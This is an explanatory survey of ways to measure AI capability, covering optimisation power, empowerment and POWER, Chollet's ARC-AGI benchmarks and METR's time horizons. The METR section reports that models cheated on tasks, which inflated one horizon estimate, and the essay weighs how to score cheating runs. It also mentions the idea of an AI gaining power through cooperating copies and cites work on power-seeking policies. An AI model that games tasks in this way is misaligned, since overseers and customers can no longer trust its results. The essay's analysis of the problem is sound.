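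Legg's objection seems right for comparisons between tasks, which are the main reason to want a common unit. On a single task with a fixed way of counting, a better outcome never gets fewer bits than a worse one, so the bits only reproduce the ranking the tester already had. But in an average over many tasks, a program that prints 10 million zeros would outscore one that composes good music.

Another commenter, Tim Tyler, pointed out that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Without a limit on time or resources, exhaustive search, which checks every option, would get the highest possible score. One response is to score what the agent has achieved by a deadline. Exhaustive search then does badly on any large problem, because it will have checked only a tiny fraction of the options. But with a deadline, the score again depends on the hardware. On a machine ten times faster,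 random search gains about 3.3 bits ($\log_2 10$).

### Skill and wealth

Rich and powerful people can also bring about improbable outcomes that they want. Hanson raised this in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, and Yudkowsky agreed that bits of optimisation are not the same as intelligence. He wrote elsewhere that someone who loses their limbs becomes less powerful, but if they can still shape the world as they want, they must be very intelligent.

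The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made the same objection more recently in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He notes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks that political power comes mainly from authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate with a leader. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. One reader replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That may be true, but it describes how an AI could gain power and doesn't answer Patel's objection to the definition.

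Comparing agents by what they achieve per unit of resource requires a common scale for resources, but nobody knows how to put a dictator's authority and an inventor's workshop on the same one. It helps to separate internal resources from external ones. Internal resources, such as processor time and working memory, affect which action an agent chooses. External resources, such as money, authority and passwords, affect which actions are available or what they accomplish. A comparison of intelligence should hold external resources equal, because someone who bribes the examiner for the answer to a puzzle has not shown more intelligence than someone who has no money and must work it out.

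A reader commenting on *Optimization* imagined two identical computers with the same software, buried on the moon. Only one has enough energy nearby to get out. The two differ enormously in optimisation power when judged by the outcomes they achieve, but they are equally intelligent if external resources are held equal.

Some resources are hard to classify. A notebook extends a person's memory, but it is also an object in the world. Similarly, a search tool could count as part of a language-model agent or as part of its situation. A tester can choose either classification but has to apply the same rule to every agent. The tester also has to choose a computing budget, which is an internal resource.

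### Why a better formula is hard to find

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of outcomes. If an agent achieves the second best of three outcomes, it gets the same score whether that outcome is almost perfect or barely better than the worst. A utility function would capture this difference by assigning each outcome a number for how good it is. The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the capability measure shouldn't depend on either.

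*Optimisation Measures*, a second post from 2023, lists six formal conditions for a measure that compares the agent's effect with the default:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities cause only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- The score is zero if expected utility, the probability-weighted average, stays at its default level.
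- Higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
- If a coin flip decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores.

The post proves that a measure satisfies all six conditions only if it is the expected value of the original utility function, rescaled so that the default scores zero. The coin-flip condition means each outcome has its own score, and an action's score is the average score of its possible outcomes. The fifth condition means these averages rank all gambles as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores can differ from the utilities only in scale and zero point.

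This conflicts with a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be interesting and reveal something that expected utility does not. Because this condition is informal, the result is not a strict impossibility proof. A clever choice of scale might still produce something useful, and according to the post, the result is only moderately strong evidence against that possibility.

Yudkowsky's formula satisfies the second, third and sixth conditions and violates the rest. The post's counterexample has three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Action A always leads to the middle outcome, while action B leads to the worst or the best outcome with equal probability.

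| | Expected utility | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Action B | 2 | 0.79 bits |

Action B gets more bits even though it is worse on average. This need not be a problem for someone who cares only about the order of outcomes, but agents often have to choose between gambles, which they can't do from the order alone.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair the formula by measuring each utility relative to the worst outcome. The score then depends on what the worst outcome is, even if it never happens. In the same example, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe with zero probability and a utility of minus a million raises that score to 1.58 bits.

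The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the coin-flip condition. His proposal, described in *Optimisation Measures*, starts with how much an action disturbs the world, meaning how far it moves the probabilities of outcomes away from the default. An action's optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that is not counted. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a task has two outcomes and a default success rate of 50%, an agent that raises the rate to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores 2.33 bits.

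The proposal satisfies the other five conditions if it includes an additional rule for actions that make things worse. But it cannot score a single outcome, because it works only with probabilities, which a tester would have to estimate from repeated runs. It also still has the problem of choosing a default, and it does not account for resources.

### Measuring options instead of results

Two other formal measures describe what an agent could bring about from its current position. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the first, called empowerment, in 2005. Salge and colleagues (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it senses later. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably transmit over a connection. Here the agent's possible sequences of $n$ actions are the messages, and its sensor readings afterwards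 are what arrives:

$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a_1, \dots, a_n)} I(a_1, \dots, a_n;\, s_{t+n})$$

$I$ is the information that the actions give about the later sensor state $s_{t+n}$, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that in a deterministic world, this maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that only the agent's potential actions matter, not what it actually does.

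Researchers have mainly used empowerment to motivate agents. For example, in an experiment from *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an agent in a four-room grid always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment, calculated five steps ahead.

The second measure is POWER, from Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. It is based on the average value that an ideal agent could obtain from a state $s$ over many possible goals:

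$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Each goal is a reward function $R$, drawn at random from some distribution. $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward that the best behaviour would earn starting from state $s$, with later rewards counting less according to a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent gets it whatever it does, and the factor in front rescales the result.

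A small example shows what both measures leave out. An agent is in a room divided into a 3 × 3 grid of cells. In each step, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay still. From the centre it can reach all nine cells in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. From a corner it can reach six cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

In a simple version of POWER, the goal is one of the nine cells, chosen at random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is there after two steps. An ideal agent succeeds for all nine goals from the centre, but only six from a corner. We can also compare an expert, which always takes the shortest path to its goal, with a novice, which moves at random.

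| Agent | Starting cell | Empowerment | Simple POWER | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Centre | 3.17 bits | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert | Corner | 2.58 bits | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Novice | Centre | 3.17 bits | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Novice | Corner | 2.58 bits | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Empowerment and POWER depend only on the starting cell, so a novice in the centre scores higher than an expert in the corner, even though the expert reaches its goal six times as often. Both measure an agent's holdings, meaning the options its position gives it, while the success rate depends on both holdings and skill.

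With more resources, an agent can reach more outcomes without becoming more skilled. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a version of empowerment that counts only the action sequences an agent's budget allows. If an agent in the centre has fuel for only one move, it can reach five cells, and its empowerment falls to 2.32 bits, less than that of an agent in a corner with fuel for two moves. Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that only part of an agent's future state may matter to it. If the agent senses only which row it is in, it can produce three different readings from either the centre or the corner, so the centre has no advantage.

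Turner and colleagues also define a "suboptimal POWER", which replaces the ideal agent with a less capable one. In the example, this is the agent's actual success rate, so it reflects skill as well as position. Dividing it by the simple POWER of the starting cell does not isolate skill, because the expert scores 1 in both places but the novice scores 0.11 in the centre and 0.17 in the corner, although it moves at random in both. Starting both agents from the same cell avoids this distortion.

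## Capability as efficiency in learning new tasks

Two agents that start a task from the same position may have practised it by different amounts. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can increase a system's skill by collecting more training data or writing the necessary knowledge into the program. IBM's programmers, for example, wrote chess knowledge into Deep Blue. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither the system nor its developers anticipated.

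### Chollet's formula

The formula starts from the solution to a task, meaning the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill. Chollet measures its length by Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter had applied to environments. He then uses four concepts:

- The scope is the set of tasks that the measure covers.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it meets the task.
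- Experience is the share that it picks up from training on the task. Only new and relevant information counts, so the thousandth near-identical example adds almost nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training leaves open. It is 0 if the shortest program that does best in training also solves the real task, and close to 1 if that program hardly helps.

The intelligence of a system over a scope is then:

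$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

For each task $T$, $\omega_T$ is the value placed on the task and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill. $C$ is a possible course of training, with probability $p_C$. $GD$, $P$ and $E$ are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two systems reach the same skill of 0.8 on a task with a value of 1, and each has only one possible course of training.

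| | Quick learner | Trained specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.4 = **1.2** | 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9 = **0.09** |

An ordinary benchmark would rate the two systems equal. Chollet's formula scores the quick learner much higher, because it had less of the solution to begin with, learned less of it in training and had to work out more for itself. Yudkowsky's ratio of achievement to resources has the flaw of rewarding agents for stopping early. Chollet's formula avoids this by fixing the level of skill first and then measuring how much information the system needed to reach it.

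Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one relies on a quantity that no program can compute in every case. It also counts only information as a resource, though Chollet mentioned that other versions could include computation, time, energy and risk. A system that tried billions of candidate programs until one fitted the training examples could get a very high score, since it would need little prior knowledge and little experience.

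The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The doubt seems even stronger for capability. A hospital that needs a surgeon cares whether the candidate can operate, and much less about how many operations she needed to learn. Chollet's measure is most relevant when nobody knows in advance what the tasks will be.

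### The ARC puzzles

Along with the formula, Chollet published a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to let every object fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to other puzzles doesn't help.

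The test is designed to hold priors and experience roughly equal for everyone, and doesn't calculate any term in the formula. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object and basic geometry, and each puzzle gives a handful of examples.

Later measures of efficiency also included compute. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* justifies this on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources, as well as solving them. The foundation also limits compute in its competitions. One competition allowed entrants $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

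According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmark's history, most approaches did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% by training their models further during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

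ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but required more steps of reasoning, so people took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition solved 24% of the puzzles, at about 20 cents per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not have to meet the competition's limits on compute, reached 77.1% in February 2026.

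### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the 135 games.

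The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a human takes. An action is an input to the game. Reasoning, running code and trying out moves internally are all free. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent finishes in $a_l$, the agent's score for the level is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Unfinished levels score 0. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize wanted to penalise agents that blindly try everything. In a trial competition in 2025, the top two entries both did something close to that, and the winner scored 12.58%.

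The score for a game is a weighted average in which each level's weight equals its level number. The following invented game has four levels.

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3 and the weights add up to 10, so the agent scores 30%. It finished three of the four levels, but it wasted actions on two of them and failed the most heavily weighted one. ARC Prize also caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/10 or 60%, so that an agent cannot make up for failing a hard level by playing easy ones very fast. The agent's attempt at level 4 ends after 200 actions, five times the human figure, at which point finishing would earn only 4% of the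 level's credit. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

The human baseline comes from members of the public who played each game for the first time. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them completed. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the players who finished it, which makes it a fairly demanding standard.

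*ARC Prize 2025* treats action efficiency as learning efficiency, but the two can differ considerably. Suppose the shortest route through a level takes 40 actions, and a human finishes in 50 and an agent in 60. The human needed 10 extra actions to find out how the game works, and the agent needed twice as many. The agent still scores 69% for the level, because most of the actions in both counts were needed just to follow the route. Subtracting the length of the shortest route from both counts before comparing them would give a better measure of learning. ARC Prize estimates the shortest routes but doesn't use them in the score.

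It is also debatable which ability limits agents in these games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception, or how well a model makes sense of a grid of numbers, and not on planning. ARC Prize disagrees, citing a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. ARC Prize concludes that the model could already read the grid. The test isn't conclusive, because the harness let the model run code on the grids it had seen, which may have helped it perceive them.

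When the benchmark was released, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. With the higher-scoring harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using actions less efficiently than humans even after it could finish the games. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

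Despite its advantage, Astra cost more than the human players. That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Learning or preparation

A model can do well on a new puzzle because it learns quickly or because its developers trained it on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that such training explains part of the progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, few of the hidden puzzles differ much from those the model has trained on.

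ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation presented the grids as numbers and did not mention colours or the benchmark's name, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, much of which is public, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

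Even a very small model can score well on a test it has been prepared for. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that a lab at the company Cognizant trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, after a little over four hours on one chip, and about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers had designed the model around two-dimensional grids, so they supplied some of the relevant knowledge themselves.

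Such results could also count as efficient learning. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained another small model from scratch, and considers the benchmark a good test of learning from little data because it has only about 1,000 puzzles. Chollet's formula gives a model credit for having seen so little. But Vakde also notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles, which makes the generalisation difficulty low. Neither small model could do anything outside its puzzles, whereas a large language model with the same score can do a great deal, and the score alone does not show this difference.

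ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to be harder to prepare for. The hidden games are more difficult than the public ones and mostly work in different ways. The foundation excludes results on the public games from its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Results with the Duke harness support this caution. The researchers developed it on three public games, and it greatly improved Opus 4.6's score on the variant mentioned above but left the score at 0% on another game.

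These precautions prevent a model from memorising the hidden games, as long as the games have not leaked, but a company could still generate thousands of other games with unknown rules and train a model to explore them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises only to discount it as far as possible.

Astra's notes suggest that it did learn during the test. In each game it wrote down, in its own compact shorthand, what the objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. A memorised strategy would not contain the details of a game the model had never seen. Still, training on similar games could have taught it how to investigate a small grid world efficiently, and that skill might not transfer to an unfamiliar laboratory or company. Astra probably learns new games of this kind very efficiently, but separate tests would be needed to show how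 efficiently it learns other things.

### Counting what a model already knows

Chollet's formula requires the tester to know how much of a task's solution the system had at the start. Nobody can work this out for a model trained on most public text. Only knowledge that helps with the task counts as a prior, so the tester cannot use the size of the training data instead. For a sliding-block game, a few thousand descriptions of similar games might matter, unlike a billion pages about cooking.

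The ARC tests avoid the problem by choosing tasks that need only core knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 contains no letters, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". Extra knowledge is therefore unnecessary, but it can still help. A model that has read the source code of many games can probably guess what a key does better than the designers intended. The human players also had prior knowledge, including years of experience with objects and, for many of them, video games.

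ARC Prize also checks that the games differ from one another. If one program solves two games and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring how much of one solution is already contained in another. Applying the idea to a language model would be much harder, because nobody has a list of the programs the model has in effect learned.

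Some systems make their priors easier to inspect. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver without a neural network. It combines evolutionary search with hand-written detectors for core knowledge, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Anyone can read the code to see what knowledge it contains, but turning that knowledge into a number for the formula would still require the uncomputable quantity the formula depends on.

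Chollet and ARC Prize do not claim that any of their tests can settle whether a system is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Before Astra's result, ARC Prize had announced that solving ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that anyone had built AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It describes the benchmark series as a way to find what people can still learn more efficiently than AI, so each new version should target the remaining gap.

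That is a sensible way to run a series of tests, but it means that a low score is evidence of a gap, at least if the harness isn't to blame, while a high score mostly leads to a new test. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Such tests may have no winning state at which to stop counting actions, in which case the foundation will need another measure to compare AI with people.

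## Capability as the length of human work an agent can complete

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people by counting their actions in a game, which works only if both have the same actions available. METR instead uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when an agent succeeds at it half the time. The agent's own speed doesn't affect this measure. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

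### The case for human time

Most benchmarks are only useful for a short time. Early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and then researchers need a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that could write complex programs in one go. No existing benchmark was both easy enough for the first and hard enough for the second. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and put them on one scale based on how long the tasks take humans.

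To use this scale, testers time skilled people on tasks. They don't need a theory of intelligence, and they don't have to choose weights for environments, decide what counts as a separate outcome or estimate how much an agent already knows. The unit works for tasks that take one second and, in principle, for tasks that take several months, and anyone who has managed staff knows roughly what a four-hour job is. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of tasks.

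The idea has a precedent in education. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the Lexile Framework ties a person's reading ability to an external scale.

METR also had an empirical reason to expect task length to matter. When it announced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A longer task gives them more chances to go wrong. The time a task takes humans did strongly predict whether a model would succeed, and the models of early 2025 almost always solved the shortest tasks.

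The prediction is far from perfect. AI models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and quickly finish some work that would take a person a very long time. So human time can measure difficulty only on average, over a particular set of tasks.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals a new fault.

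METR then pays people to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

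METR first tries a new model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since more tokens can lengthen the time horizon.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

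Here $p(t)$ is the probability that the agent solves a task that takes a person time $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the slope $\beta$ is how much these log odds fall each time the task length doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero, so the agent succeeds half the time. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

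Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent's odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. A customer who can tolerate one failure in five should therefore give this agent tasks no longer than that, although its headline figure is 4 hours.

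A customer who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred could rely on the agent only for tasks that take a person just over a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost perfect marking. If one task in a hundred were broken, even a flawless agent would only just reach 99%.

Even the 80% horizon can be misleading, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, $h$ and $\beta$, and so can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that better results on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. For instance, if the agent above improves only on the longest tasks, the fitted horizon might rise to 5 hours while the slope flattens to 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 48 minutes to 27, even though it hasn't become worse at any task.

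### What a horizon of two hours means

METR reports that when an agent has a 50% success rate, its results are consistent on some tasks and vary between attempts on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

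Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. A second attempt at a failed task therefore helps much less than a 50% success rate suggests, and a user who learns which tasks an agent can do may see it succeed much more than half the time.

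The measured human times can also overstate how long a task would take someone already familiar with the work. METR's contractors start each task without any background, whereas an employee knows the codebase, the customers and what was said at last week's meeting. METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster.

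Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model's time horizon is therefore always relative to a given set of tasks and a given group of people.

### From short tasks to open-ended ones

The 170 tasks in METR's original suite, from March 2025, included 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The suite also included much longer tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

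By January 2026, the best models were solving too many of the long tasks, so METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. The new suite has 228 tasks, and the number that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This changed the estimates for models METR had already tested. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 3 hours and 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from about 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) to 5 hours and 20 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

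The table shows approximate horizons from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The measured rate of this growth depends on the start date and the tasks. In the January figures, the doubling time was about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old task suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

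In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Naam estimates from METR's chart that the model's 80% horizon is about 4 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

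Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable agents, but they are hard to time. Four attempts at a task that takes a skilled person three weeks require twelve weeks of skilled work, and some of them will fail. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), warned that realistic difficult tasks often have success criteria that only a person can check, and that collecting human timings can be impractical. Longer horizons are therefore likely to depend more on guesses about how long the work would take a person.

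### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length and some longer ones that the agent usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the 12-hour estimate for it has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally because there are few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

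A rough calculation shows that having so few long tasks makes the horizon estimate imprecise. If an agent solves about half of 31 long tasks, the 95% margin of error on its success rate is about 18 percentage points either way. Repeating the runs helps little, because agents tend to solve a given task either every time or never. With a slope of 0.6, the success rate near the horizon falls by about 15 points each time task length doubles. With an error of 18 points, the horizon could therefore be anywhere from a little under half to a little over twice the estimate, or about 5 to 27 hours for an estimate of 12 hours. The upper end of METR's actual interval is much higher, presumably because hardly any tasks are long enough to show where the agent begins to fail.

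The same shortage means that how a few runs are scored can change the estimate greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 when cheating counted as success. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the higher figure comes mostly from extrapolating the fitted curve.

No method of scoring attempts in which the model cheats is obviously correct. Counting them as failures ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly. Leaving them out makes the test easier if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work that no customer would accept. The lowest figure, which comes from counting cheating as failure, seems the most useful for someone who wants to use the agent, while someone worried about hidden ability should also consider the other figures.

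Statistical choices have smaller effects, but these effects grow as models approach the limit of what the task suite can measure. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it applied regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme values. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

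The trend's future is even less certain than the current level. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

METR defends its exponential trend by pointing out that an exponential fitted the 2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it acknowledges that a logistic curve looks exponential at first. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore a good reason to expect a few more doublings, but a much weaker reason to expect ten.

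### Does difficulty rise steadily with length?

In METR's formula, every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. In one version, they also estimated each task's difficulty from which AI models had solved it.

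In this suite, difficulty for AI models rises fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where a typical 30-minute task is barely harder than a typical 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend wasn't a quirk of the data, they divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted results on the fifth. Both of their statistical models did better than a version of METR's straight-line method on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the era of GPT-4, and for most individual AI models the difference was within the margin of error. The old and new curves almost coincide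 for the strongest AI models, so the refit corrects the earlier history of time horizons but barely changes the recent part of the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The method doesn't use release dates to calculate horizons, so it can't have built the trend into the results.

METR had considered splines but gave several reasons for not using them, including that it wanted a method people could easily understand and that the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought. It also tried a separate spline for each model, which didn't improve the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian's innovation was to use one shape for all the models, so every model's results help determine it.

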